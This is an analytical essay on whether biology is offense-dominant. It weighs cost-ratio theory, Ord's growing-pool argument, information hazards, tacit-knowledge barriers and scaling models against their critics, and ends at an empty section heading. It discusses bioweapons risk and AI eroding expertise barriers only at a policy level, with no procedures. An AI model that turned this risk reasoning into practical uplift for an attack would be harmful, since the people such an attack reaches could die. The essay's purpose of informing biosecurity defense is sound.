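# Does biology inherently favor attackers over defenders? The structural arguments and their critics

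## What it means to say that biology favors the attacker

Many researchers in biosecurity, the field that works to prevent and contain dangerous disease outbreaks, believe that biology is "offense-dominant", meaning that causing a pandemic is easier or cheaper than preventing one. If no amount of spending can remove this advantage, governments have reason to concentrate on keeping dangerous knowledge and materials out of the wrong hands. But the advantage may reflect how little the world now spends on vaccines, clean air and early detection, in which case building those defenses could end it. People disagree partly because they use "offense-dominant" to mean several different things.

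The idea of a balance between attackers and defenders comes from the study of war between states. In the late 1970s, political scientists began to ask whether the weapons and geography of a period made it easier to seize territory or to hold it, and they predicted that wars would be more likely when seizing it was easy. They called this the offense-defense balance, meaning the relative ease or cost of carrying out a given kind of attack and of defending against it. Writers on cybersecurity and biological weapons later adopted the term.

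### A ratio of costs

In 1995 the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones expressed the offense-defense balance as a ratio of the attacker's investment to the defender's. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes his example: if a state must invest $3 million in its forces to defeat a state that has invested $1 million in defense, the balance is 3:1. A higher ratio therefore means a stronger defense, while at 1:6 one dollar of attack offsets six dollars of defense. The paper itself inverts the ratio, so that a larger number means an easier attack, and readers comparing figures from different works have to check which convention each one uses.

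Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, imagined measuring the offense-defense balance through an annual exercise at a US Army training ground. The defending commander gets a fixed sum to spend on any conventional weapons on the market and has to hold a given position. The two sides repeat the engagement, with more and more money for the attacking commander, until the attacker wins an agreed share of the time, say 70 or 90 percent. The balance is the ratio of the attacker's final budget to the defender's. Nobody can run the equivalent exercise with a live pandemic, so claims about the balance in biology rest on cost estimates, models and argument.

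The imaginary exercise also shows how much an analyst must specify before the number means anything. Garfinkel and Dafoe define a balance relative to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors, and they suggest that "an" offense-defense balance is often a better expression than "the" balance. Nuclear weapons show why the objective matters. According to Lynn-Jones, most proponents of the theory think these weapons moved the balance toward defense, because a state that conquers a nuclear-armed country is likely to be destroyed in turn. That reasoning applies to an attacker whose objective is conquest, but the same weapons make it far easier for an attacker who wants only to destroy a city.

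In biology, the kind of agent matters as much as the objective. Anthrax sent through the post does not spread from person to person as a contagious virus does, so a ratio for one is a poor guide to the other. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that the older definitions treat an attack as either won or lost, although many attacks succeed by degrees and with some probability. Someone who calls a biological attack cheap may mean an outbreak in one building or a pandemic that kills millions, and the two have different costs for both attacker and defender.

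Writers differ on how large the attacker's advantage must be to count as "offense-dominant." Lynn-Jones would keep the term for very large advantages, since the balance between offense and defense is a sliding scale and most positions on it are not extreme. Biosecurity writers commonly use it for any kind of conflict in which attack is cheaper or easier than the defense needed to stop it.

### Three claims in one phrase

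The claim that biology favors the attacker may mean that attack is cheaper than defense today. It may instead mean that attack would stay cheaper at any level of spending and with any foreseeable technology, which is the claim of an inherent advantage. Or it may mean that a few people can cause damage on a very large scale.

The claim that biology favors the attacker today needs only a comparison at present levels of effort. Glaser and Kaufmann's definition in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* suits this claim because it compares what the attacker would need with the cost of the forces the defender has already deployed. Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, examined biology in an August 2025 report. They concluded that the attacker has the advantage now, according to the summary in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*.

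An inherent advantage is much harder to establish, since a single foreseeable combination of spending and technology that made defense cheaper than attack would refute it. Today's cost ratio could settle the matter only if the ratio were constant. Lynn-Jones's original definition assumes that it is, so if $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million, $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe reject that assumption, and in their model growing investment by both sides can help the attacker at first and the defender later. Predictions about technology also have a poor record. In a shorter article from the same year, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) recall that before the First World War most analysts failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had shifted ground warfare in favor of defense. That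 record should lower confidence in any forecast that covers all foreseeable technology, including one that defense will win.

The claim about large damage concerns how much harm an attack can do, not how the costs of attack and defense compare. Spraying graffiti on a wall costs less than guarding the wall, but the damage is minor. Conversely, a weapon can be enormously destructive even if the defender can stop it at modest cost. Scale still affects what counts as an adequate defense, because a society can tolerate weekly failures to prevent graffiti but not a single failure to prevent a pandemic. Much of the writing on biological risk is about who could do such damage, including Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and the work of Gregory Lewis and colleagues (2019) on information hazards, the risks that arise when true information spreads.

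A recent essay on the dangers of AI shows how the claims mix in practice. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that biology worries him more than any other area, both because of its potential for destruction and because it is difficult to defend against. On the second point, he writes that there is "an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology". He argues that disease agents spread rapidly on their own, while detection, vaccination and treatment have to be organized across large numbers of people, so much of the damage comes first unless the response is extremely fast.

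This argument is about time more than money, and it applies only to contagious agents. Such agents will always spread by themselves, but how fast they spread and how slowly defenders respond both depend on institutions and equipment. Amodei accordingly concludes that future technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense. Until it does, he expects measures that prevent an attack to provide most of the protection. He therefore claims that attackers have an advantage today and could do very large damage, but not that their advantage is inherent.

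Richard Moulange, a British specialist in AI and biosecurity, puts it more bluntly in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* (2025). He writes that "Biology is offence-dominant", and explains that causing harm with biology takes much less effort than defending against it. Effort is a looser unit than dollars, since it can include skill, time and organization. He relies on the RAND report for the reasons behind the imbalance. The rest of the post does not support reading the quoted sentence as a claim about the nature of biology. Moulange describes some tools as favoring the defender, such as forensic methods that trace a pathogen to the laboratory it came from, and he wants governments and companies to build technologies that could shift the balance toward defense. That program, which its supporters call defensive acceleration, would make little sense to someone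 who thought the attacker's advantage was permanent.

Neither man holds the strongest version of the claim, although a reader who saw only Moulange's adjective could easily think Moulange did.

### Whether there is a single balance

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, a 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct, objects to the framing of both statements. It argues that no single offense-defense balance exists, in biology or anywhere else, and that technologies do not have to have a balance of their own. It supports this with three invented countries: flat, exposed Countryland, mountainous Nationplace, and Stateground, which has long coasts.

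Suppose that Countryland wants half of Nationplace's territory. Mountains make this difficult, so the offense-defense balance is 3:1 in favor of defense. If Countryland wants all of the territory, the balance falls to 1:1, because Nationplace has too few people to defend everything. If Nationplace instead tries to seize half of Countryland, the balance is 1:6, in favor of offense, because Nationplace has built its army for attack and Countryland is exposed. The balance between the same two countries, with the same weapons, therefore depends on who attacks.

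The essay then combines the two. Countryland must spend three units on attack for each unit that Nationplace spends on defense, and six units on defense for each unit that Nationplace spends on attack. Defense is therefore twice as expensive for Countryland as offense, even though its offense is inefficient. Nationplace has the advantage either way, but each unit it spends offsets six units of Countryland's spending when it attacks and only three when it defends. Both countries therefore have a reason to strike first. Multiplying the two ratios (3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2) gives a "compound" balance of 1:2, which favors offense.

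The example also covers defenses that move danger elsewhere. Countryland builds walls along its borders, which improves its position against Nationplace from 1:6 to 1:1 and raises the compound balance to 3:1. Stateground, however, has a secret stock of highly transmissible biological weapons. It has never used them against Countryland because it feared the disease would come back across the border and could not afford defenses to protect its own people. Countryland's walls now provide that protection. The essay supposes that the balance between Countryland and Stateground becomes 1:50, and it averages this with the improved 3:1 by taking the geometric mean, the square root of the product. The result is about 1:4, so a purely defensive project has made the whole system more favorable to attack.

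All these numbers are invented, and the essay says that nobody has settled how to combine several balances into one. The example shows that a defense can shift danger, but not how often this happens. It also depends on walls that, oddly, keep an outbreak inside Countryland but do nothing to stop one from starting there. Cleaner air in Countryland's buildings, by contrast, would make the weapon less effective against its target. A closer biological parallel to the walls is a vaccine that an attacking state gives its own population, since it removes the same fear of infection at home that had restrained Stateground.

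The essay also concedes a limit to its objection. The reversal from 3:1 to 1:6 requires two parties who could each attack the other. For some catastrophic risks, such as the essay's example of a lone bioterrorist, it makes sense to treat one side as always the defender. No government would respond to such a person by releasing a pathogen of its own, so the reverse ratio does not apply, and neither does the compound balance or the incentive to strike first with the same kind of weapon. The essay keeps its objection for rival states, and also for well-resourced terrorist groups and AI systems acting on their own, where a pre-emptive strike may look attractive. This limit matters for judging Amodei because his discussion of biology is mostly about disturbed individuals and small groups, and the case that worries him most is the one where asking about a single balance makes the most sense.

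An attacker favored by the ratio can still lose. At a balance of 1:1,000, a government that could spend more than a thousand times as much as the terrorist would still hold off the attack.

Much of the difficulty for attackers has been acquiring tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. In an interview with Moulange, Wiblin (2026) describes it as the barrier that experts long trusted to keep biological weapons out of reach. Moulange argues that recent AI models have begun to erode it.

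How much a defender must spend depends on the type of protection. Agent-specific defense works against one pathogen or a few, as most vaccines do, and an attacker may be able to get around it by choosing a different pathogen. Agent-agnostic defense works against many pathogens, known or not. One example is air filtration. Another, which Moulange favors, is sequencing all the genetic material in sewage to look for organisms that nobody has seen before.

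Some spending makes both attack and defense cheaper, because much of biology is dual use: the same knowledge or tool can protect or harm. Moulange's example is computer-aided protein design, which can help block a disease or, about as easily, make one worse. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) describes the same problem in AI, which can improve the detection of an attack but also help someone prepare one.

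## More people able to attack, and more knowledge within their reach

As dual-use knowledge becomes cheaper and easier to apply, more people could use it to do serious harm. The best-known argument based on this trend is in *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's future by Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford.

### Ord's growing pool

Ord starts with how quickly biological techniques spread. At first only a handful of leading biologists can use a new method, but soon people with doctorates in the field can use it, and then millions with undergraduate training. Scientists needed 13 years and about $500 million to read the first human genome, and 15 years later a laboratory could read one for less than $1,000. Students in a science competition were using two major new genetic techniques about two years after they were invented.

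Ord welcomes most of this but warns that "democratization also means proliferation." Very few people want to cause a global catastrophe, but the more people can use a dangerous technique, the more likely it is that one of those few can. In an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he said that the pool of people with this ability could grow thousands or millions of times larger. His main example of the motive is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that by his count killed 22 people with chemical weapons in the 1990s and tried but failed to make an anthrax weapon.

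Ord estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or another permanent loss of humanity's potential) in the coming century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. The lower estimate is based on how long humans have survived. If natural causes had carried a 1 percent risk of extinction per century, our species would have had about a two-in-a-billion chance (0.99 to the power of 2,000) of surviving the roughly 2,000 centuries it has existed.

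That reasoning does not apply to pathogens that people design. Evolution favors pathogens that spread, and killing the host often hinders spread, but a human designer could aim to kill. Ord considers accidents in well-meaning research, weapons built by states, and small groups that want to kill everyone. He thinks these groups are probably the least capable now, but guesses that they account for more of the risk over the century than states do. Much of his 1 in 30 estimate therefore depends on the pool argument.

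Ord does not call biology offense-dominant in his chapter on pandemics. He writes that medicine and public health already give some protection against engineered diseases and that governments could adapt them further, although he considers them underfunded and unevenly spread. He also welcomed newer protective technologies, such as better air filtration, some years later in *The Precipice Revisited*. He gives reasons to expect more attempted attacks, but does not compare the cost of an attack with the cost of stopping it.

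### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that each capable person has a one-in-a-million chance of attacking in any given year. With N such people, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N. This is 0.1 percent for 1,000 people, about 10 percent for 100,000 and 63 percent for a million, even though no individual has become more likely to attack. The chance also grows over time, reaching the same 63 percent for 100,000 people over ten years.

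The formula assumes that people decide independently of one another. But attackers may belong to a group, and a cult with a thousand members makes one decision, not a thousand. One attack could also inspire others, or frighten governments into restricting access to the technique.

A further assumption is that motive is unrelated to skill. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* gives a reason to doubt this. Doctors know how to poison people and engineers know how to bring down bridges, but they very rarely do, which the essay attributes to long training that also instills a moral code. If that is right, people who gain the ability without the training would be more dangerous on average than today's experts, and the experts' good record would be a poor guide to how these newcomers would behave. The assumption could also be wrong in the opposite direction, if people who want to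 commit mass murder tend to lack the patience for laboratory work.

The example also counts failed attacks. If only one attack in a hundred succeeded, the chance of a successful attack by any of a million capable people would be about 1 percent a year.

### Which information is most dangerous

Who is able to attack depends partly on what others have published. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that security rules in biology concentrate on physical materials, while information is increasingly the greater worry. Information can substitute for money, equipment or experience, so attackers who lack these may gain the most from a publication that replaces them.

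Most harmful projects require several pieces of information, and according to the paper, the hardest missing piece is the most hazardous to reveal. In another invented example, an unskilled person has a 1 in 2 chance of working out each of two easier pieces and a 1 in 1,000 chance of working out the hardest, so the chance of getting all three is 1 in 4,000. Publishing one of the easy pieces raises this to 1 in 2,000, but publishing the hard piece raises it to 1 in 4. For a skilled team that already had an even chance of finding the hard piece, publishing it would only double the team's chance of success.

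The right policy therefore depends on who the attackers are. If they are few and sophisticated, Lewis and colleagues think researchers can share easily discovered findings widely, because such attackers probably know them already and defenders may benefit. But publicizing even such findings can be risky if the attackers are numerous and unskilled, a group Ord expects to grow, because many of them would never have made the discovery alone.

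Information can also motivate people to seek biological weapons, whereas the calculation above held motive fixed. According to the paper, Japan inferred from the Geneva protocols' ban on biological weapons that Western powers found them useful, and this inspired its program in the Second World War. American alarm about bioterrorism later prompted Al-Qaeda to start a program too.

Three cases show how hard it is to tell in advance whom a publication will help. In 2001, Australian researchers who wanted to control wild mice reported a modified mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result raised the fear that someone could make smallpox resistant to its vaccine. Some critics thought the paper should not have been published. Other experts thought it helped defenders by showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough and by prompting work on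 drugs against smallpox. Lewis and colleagues lean toward caution because the worst case would threaten civilization and the finding gave a motivated attacker a large part of the necessary knowledge.

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu began in 2011, when two laboratories produced evidence that the virus could become contagious among mammals. H5N1 was already deadly to people, killing 454 of the 860 with laboratory-confirmed infections by 2018, but it did not spread reliably between them. An advisory board to the US government recommended against publishing the papers, and a moratorium on such research followed, though governments later mostly lifted it. Opponents feared that publication would make an attacker's work much easier. Supporters replied that secrecy would also hinder surveillance, because health agencies needed to know which changes to watch for in wild viruses.

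Secrecy about botulinum toxin H seems to have done more harm than good. In 2013, researchers reported that they had found this new type of toxin and that existing antitoxins did not neutralize it. They withheld its genetic sequence from public databases, and the journal agreed because nobody yet had a treatment. But this also limited the number of groups that could develop one. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. The secrecy had delayed the discovery that the original alarm was largely mistaken.

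The paper recommends disclosing hazardous findings in whatever way most helps defenders relative to attackers. That may mean publishing in full, checking who gets access, or publishing a result without drawing attention to its misuse. This advice would be pointless if information always favored attackers.

### From a growing pool to 1 in 30

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) accepts many of the facts in Ord's chapter but denies that they support its estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. He finds well-known material on laboratory escapes, Soviet weapons and the falling cost of biotechnology, but no argument that leads from it to that estimate. Ord's passage on the growing pool of people able to attack ends with questions about what will happen once a group like Aum Shinrikyo can start a pandemic. Thorstad replies that "questions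 are not arguments." He also disputes the example, arguing that Aum Shinrikyo did not seek to destroy humanity.

Thorstad also thinks Ord selects the frightening details. Ord reports that the Soviet program employed 9,000 scientists and stockpiled tons of smallpox and plague, but he omits a leading expert's judgment, quoted by Thorstad, that as far as anyone can tell the program never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of even a single battle. A thousand-page study for the US government of research that makes pathogens more dangerous contained no scenario with more than 80 million deaths and did not mention existential risk. Thorstad thinks even the 1 in 10,000 estimate for natural pandemics lacks support, because the long survival of the species shows only that the natural risk was small, and it could have been smaller than 1 in 10,000.

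This criticism is fair as applied to Ord's 1 in 30 figure. To get there from a growing pool of potential attackers, he would have to estimate how many people will be capable, how many of them will try, how often they will succeed and how bad the result will be, and he offers no such chain of estimates. Information hazards may be part of the reason. When Wiblin and colleagues asked Ord how far he had held back from describing the worst possibilities, he answered "Quite a lot." He also conceded that outsiders cannot simply trust people who say they have heard frightening things. Readers therefore cannot check whatever part of the case he left out.

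A reader replied to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum that evidence from the past and present is a poor guide to the decades ahead. Ord's estimate runs to 2100, and amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it is today. The Soviet program is a poor guide for the same reason, since it worked with the science of the 1980s. This objection explains how the risk could be high even though the present is calm, but it is not evidence that the risk is high. Another commenter pointed out that vaccines and protective equipment will also improve over those decades.

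James Fodor responds to that last point in *Critical Review of The Precipice* (2020). He objects that Ord counts only the people who might misuse a technique as it spreads, when the number who want to use it to detect, prevent and cure disease grows too. Far more research goes into preventing disease than into causing it, so Fodor expects treatments, tests and vaccines to advance faster than the means of attack.

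The passage on the growing pool leaves out defenders, although Ord discusses public health later in the chapter. But extra defenders do not cancel extra attackers one for one. They can make an attempt less likely to succeed or less harmful, but they can do little about the chance that somebody tries. In the invented example, growth from 1,000 capable people to a million raises the expected number of attacks from one in a thousand years to one a year. To bring the yearly risk back to 0.1 percent, defenders would have to stop about 999 of every 1,000 attacks. Whether they could afford to do this depends on what defence costs, which cannot be worked out by counting the people on each side.

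Fodor also doubts that a pathogen could kill everyone, since even a 90 percent death rate would leave hundreds of millions of people alive. This is a strong objection to an estimate of existential risk, but a much weaker one to the claim that biology favors the attacker, because a pandemic that killed one person in a hundred would still be among the worst disasters in history.

### The record of attacks

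If a larger pool of people able to attack means more attacks, attacks should have increased by now. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, points out that the cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, alongside dozens of other advances in biology, while the frequency and damage of biological attacks have not noticeably changed. He finds the same stability in cybersecurity and in deaths from war since 1400. He tentatively suggests that this is because attackers usually have to defend themselves too. Hackers need to secure their own computers and invaders have to hold the land they take, so a technology that helps attack or defense does not change the balance of power much.

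Several readers replied that this explanation fails for biological weapons. Wei Dai observed that a person who wants to destroy the world with one is not also a defender. David Manheim added that if Tabarrok's explanation of the past is correct, people should worry more about biological weapons, because it does not cover them. The commenter gwern argued that history cannot rule out weapons that nobody has yet chosen to build. Physicists could have designed nuclear bombs far larger than any in existence, but fewer than ten countries were ever in a position to consider doing so, and normal governments had no use for them.

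The historical record is thin in any case. In their 2025 article *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, the weapons historians Glenn Cross and Seth Carus count only about two dozen countries with organized biological weapons programs since 1900, and never more than ten at once. Most programs had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon. Only Japan has used such weapons on a large scale, against China in the Second World War. Cross and Carus know of no use since the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States.

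If the chance of an attack had been 10 percent every year, 24 quiet years would have had a probability of about 8 percent, so the record is evidence against a rate that high. At 3 percent a year, the probability would have been 48 percent. Ord's 1 in 30, spread evenly over a century, is about 1 in 3,000 a year, and at that rate 24 years without a catastrophe would be 99 percent likely. The quiet period therefore does not help distinguish his estimate from one a hundred times lower. Ord warns in the book that deaths from war and terrorism come mostly from a few enormous events, so an average over a short period tends to understate the danger.

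The record offers more evidence about attempts than about catastrophes. If the number of capable people had already grown a thousandfold while motives stayed the same, attempts should have become more common, but neither Tabarrok nor Cross and Carus see such a rise. The motive may be so rare that even a much larger group of capable people seldom includes someone who has it. Or cheap sequencing may not have made many people capable, since reading a genome is only one part of laboratory work.

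Cross and Carus's main argument is about states. They reject what they call technological determinism, the view that scientific progress drives governments to build biological weapons. Governments have mostly avoided such weapons because they have little military use and because of the strong international norm against them. Recent advances in biology have changed neither, and the number of suspected state programs is historically low. In its April 2025 assessment, the US government named only Russia and North Korea as having offensive programs.

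The article itself gives a reason to doubt this count. Western intelligence badly underestimated the Soviet program, and the article judges that current methods are largely unable to detect small covert ones. The argument about motive is stronger. A government has good reason to fear that a contagious weapon could spread back to its own population, especially after COVID-19. But Ord's argument is about people who want to kill indiscriminately, and the article makes an exception for them. It holds that, among non-state actors, only apocalyptic groups are likely to seek harm on the scale of a pandemic, and adds that exhaustive searches have not identified any such group today.

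### Skill that is hard to write down

Another objection is that far fewer people are capable of an attack than the spread of information suggests. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programs at George Mason University, has made this case most fully. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she examined past programs, including the American and Soviet ones, and concluded that having the necessary information and experts was not enough, because success also depended on intangible factors such as how scientists shared practical skills. One Soviet plant needed five years to produce an anthrax weapon that another institute had designed, even with detailed instructions and samples. It succeeded only after members of the original team came to help.

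If a well-funded state laboratory could not work from written instructions, a lone amateur would presumably do worse. In the invented example, most of the million people who could read the relevant papers would not count as capable. Civilian training does not easily close the gap either. George Mason University (2024) reports her view that new tools and AI do not remove the barrier, because each tool requires new expertise to solve the problems it creates.

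Lewis and colleagues accept that tacit knowledge may be an important barrier. They note that the hardest thing for an attacker to acquire may be practical skill rather than an experimental result. If so, their reasoning implies that anything that let people gain that skill without years in a laboratory would be more hazardous than most scientific papers. *The Precipice* also mentions tacit knowledge as a possible reason why biological weapons have killed so few people, so Ord and his critics differ mainly over how long the barrier will last. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an admiring summary of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book, rejects the idea that such weapons are easy to make, but only "given current technology."

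Some researchers think the barrier is already weaker than people assume. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to build an explosive, which shows that a determined individual can sometimes do work that seems to require a specialist. The case is weaker evidence about biology, because living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave less predictably than chemicals. AI systems pose a more direct challenge to the barrier, since they can answer a beginner's questions as they arise. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, holds that language models can already substitute for some knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire.

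## The costs of attack and defense, and how they change with scale

The number of attacks a society can stop depends on what each side has to spend. *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, an August 2025 RAND report by Aveggio, Patel, Nevo and Webster, identifies five asymmetries between attackers and defenders. Four favor attackers: pathogens spread quickly, attacks are cheap, there are many possible threats, and attackers can fail and try again. The fifth favors defenders, who have better access to knowledge and materials.

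The Pandora Report (2025), a newsletter on biological and chemical weapons, reprints RAND's summary of the work. The researchers conclude that attackers have the advantage today because four asymmetries favor attackers and one favors defenders. They did no quantitative analysis and present the paper as groundwork for it. Counting the asymmetries also treats them as equally important, though one could outweigh the rest. The literature is thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on the risks of advanced AI, cites only one study for its statement that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity.

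### Biology, technology or institutions

The asymmetries would be an inherent advantage only if they came from biology itself and not from present technology or institutions. Speed of spread, the asymmetry behind Amodei's argument, is the most plausibly biological. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, also relies largely on it to argue that attackers have the advantage in biotechnology.

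Suppose that infections double every three days. They grow about a thousandfold in 30 days and about a millionfold in 60, so defenders who respond on day 30 instead of day 60 face a thousandth as many infections. Measures that lengthened the doubling time to six days would achieve the same reduction by day 60 without a faster response. The attacker's lead therefore depends on how soon defenders respond and how much they slow the spread, as well as on the pathogen's ability to replicate.

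*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* compares the hundreds of thousands of dollars it might cost to make a pathogen with the billions that defenders spend year after year on vaccine doses, stockpiles and staff. This compares the cost of one attempt with the cost of protecting everyone. It also leaves out the attacker's spending on failed attempts, skilled staff and concealment, which can be high. One Soviet plant, for example, needed five years to reproduce an existing anthrax weapon. Part of the gap comes from the number of people who need protection, and no technology will change that number. Much of the rest comes from defending against one pathogen at a time, with products that each person has to receive.

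Defense can be a good investment even when it costs far more than attack. The Pandora Report cites an estimate from the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, that COVID-19 cost the United States $18 trillion. At that figure, a $5 billion-a-year defense program would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by about 0.03 percentage points, even if an attack cost only $500,000.

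More than 1,500 known pathogens infect humans, and engineering could add others. An attacker needs only one and chooses the time and place, while defenders have to prepare for all of them everywhere. The number of pandemic threats is smaller, because the total includes pathogens that hardly spread from person to person. The variety of pathogens is a biological fact, but it burdens defenders mainly to the extent that they rely on defenses designed for specific pathogens.

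Attackers can also keep trying after they fail, but only, as Moulange puts it, until someone catches or deters them. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the police also have a 20 percent chance of catching the attacker after each failure, the chance of ever succeeding falls to about 5 percent. Contagion makes a single success very harmful, but the number of attempts an attacker can make depends on policing and forensic science.

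The defenders' one advantage comes almost entirely from their institutions. Governments, universities and drug companies have more money and equipment than attackers and can work openly, while attackers have to hide. Aveggio and colleagues warn that this advantage may be hard to maintain as biotechnology becomes cheaper and less centralized. While it lasts, it may matter more than a count of one in five suggests, because an attacker who cannot make a weapon gains nothing from how fast it would spread.

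### Rising investment on both sides

RAND's comparison describes the balance at today's level of effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how a balance changes as both sides invest more. They start with a contest success function, a formula for calculating the attacker's expected success from each side's investment, and then increase both investments together.

Attackers can go around a wall that covers half of a border, so completing it makes it far more than twice as effective. Doubling both sides' resources can therefore change the result. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line, which France did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

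One of their two main models concerns zero days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. The expected number is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

where S is the number of flaws that only the attacker knows, N is the number of all flaws, and A and D are the attacker's and defender's effort. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The first term is the number of flaws that the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share that the defender has missed.

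Suppose a program has 10 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them with equal effort. If each finds two, the defender has missed 80 percent of the flaws, so the attacker can expect to have 1.6 zero days, meaning flaws that the defender hasn't found. The number rises to 2.5 when each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and 0 at ten. When both sides search little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching mostly gives the attacker flaws that the defender has missed. Later, the defender has found most of the flaws, so more searching leaves the attacker with fewer zero days. With equal effort, the number peaks in this model when each side has found half of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

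The cost ratio rises and falls in the same way. To expect one zero day, the attacker needs an effort of 1.25 when the defender's is 2, an effort of 2 when it is 5, and an effort of 5 when it is 8. One unit of attack therefore offsets 1.6 units of defense at the lowest of these levels, 2.5 at the middle one, and 1.6 at the highest. A constant ratio like Lynn-Jones's cannot represent this variation.

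Their model of a ground invasion produces the same pattern. Suppose a front has ten points, each with room for one unit of troops per side, and an attacker needs twice the defender's force to break through. Because the defender does not know where the attack will come, it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates. With one unit of troops on each side, a force of 0.8 units breaks through. This rises to 1.2 when each side has three units and falls to zero when each has five. With five units, the defender has half a unit at each point, which is enough to stop the one unit that the attacker can fit there.

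### Conditions for the pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are sufficient for offensive-then-defensive scaling, although it can also arise without them:

- Local defense superiority: where the defender has covered a point as fully as possible, an attack on that point almost always fails.
- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender covers every point this fully.
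- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to have much better coverage than the defender of at least one point, and to succeed there.
- Aggregative success: the whole attack achieves something significant if it succeeds at any point, and almost nothing if it fails at all of them.

Missile defense probably does not allow defensive saturation. Suppose that a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, that each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of stopping its target, and that every missile that gets past hits the ship. If the attacker launches 10 missiles, about 5 hit. If both sides fire ten times as many, about 50 hit. The expected number of hits is E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A), where A is the number of missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor works, and Q the chance that a missile hits if nothing stops it.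 For any fixed ratio of interceptors to missiles, the number of hits is proportional to the size of the exchange.

The ship could escape this only by surrounding itself with a virtual wall of interceptors, but the interceptors would probably obstruct or destroy one another first. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think that greater numbers are likely to favor the attacker throughout. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares weapons of mass destruction in general to this kind of case, citing the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American program that failed to produce an impermeable shield against nuclear missiles. The comparison holds for biology only if defenders against disease cannot reach saturation either.

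### Counting the gaps in biological defense

Garfinkel and Dafoe do not apply their model to disease. They mention pathogen attacks only as a case for future work, although they suggest in a War on the Rocks article that the pattern can help predict shifts in a wide range of domains. The application to pathogens below is therefore an illustration, not their finding.

Suppose defenders rely on agent-specific defenses, so that each of about 1,500 known human pathogens is a separate point of attack. If the attacker can use 50 of them and the defenders can protect against 50, about 48 of the attacker's pathogens will be undefended on average (50 × 1,450/1,500). The defenders will have blocked fewer than two, because the two sides seldom choose the same pathogen. Eric Rescorla, whose work Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, argued in 2005 that finding software flaws does defenders little good for the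 same reason.

More effort on both sides helps the attacker until each has covered 750 of the 1,500 pathogens, and the gaps in the defense disappear only when both have covered them all. Engineered variants add to the number of pathogens that defenders must cover. If they raised the total to 15,000, the turning point would move to 7,500, and if attackers could create variants faster than defenders could prepare for them, defenders would never close the gaps.

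These figures assume that the attacker chooses at random. An attacker who knows which diseases have vaccines can avoid them, so a single unprotected pathogen is enough. *Countermeasures and substitution effects in biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that attackers may be less flexible. It cites a vague impression that many Soviet weapons scientists specialized in one type of microbe. Such specialists might try to defeat a new vaccine before switching to another disease. The essay advises caution about narrow countermeasures in either case. However, if attackers and defenders were both drawn to the same notorious diseases, defenders would close more gaps than the formula predicts. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that this kind of overlap also helps defenders of software.

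Agent-agnostic defense makes the attack surface much smaller because pathogens reach people by only a few routes. Suppose there are four: air, touch, food and water, and insects. If the attacker and defender each spend 2 units of effort, the attacker expects to find one gap, and at 4 units each, no gaps remain. But each unit of defensive effort now has to cover an entire route, which costs far more than one vaccine. Covering all four routes would be cheaper than covering 1,500 pathogens only if covering a route cost less than 375 times as much as covering a pathogen.

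The cost of defense may be manageable, at least against airborne threats. In a separate study, RAND researchers judged physical defenses against three kinds of airborne pandemic to be plausible. They concluded that investments within a single government's means could help make a country resilient, but said their analysis needs much more work.

### Where disease departs from the model

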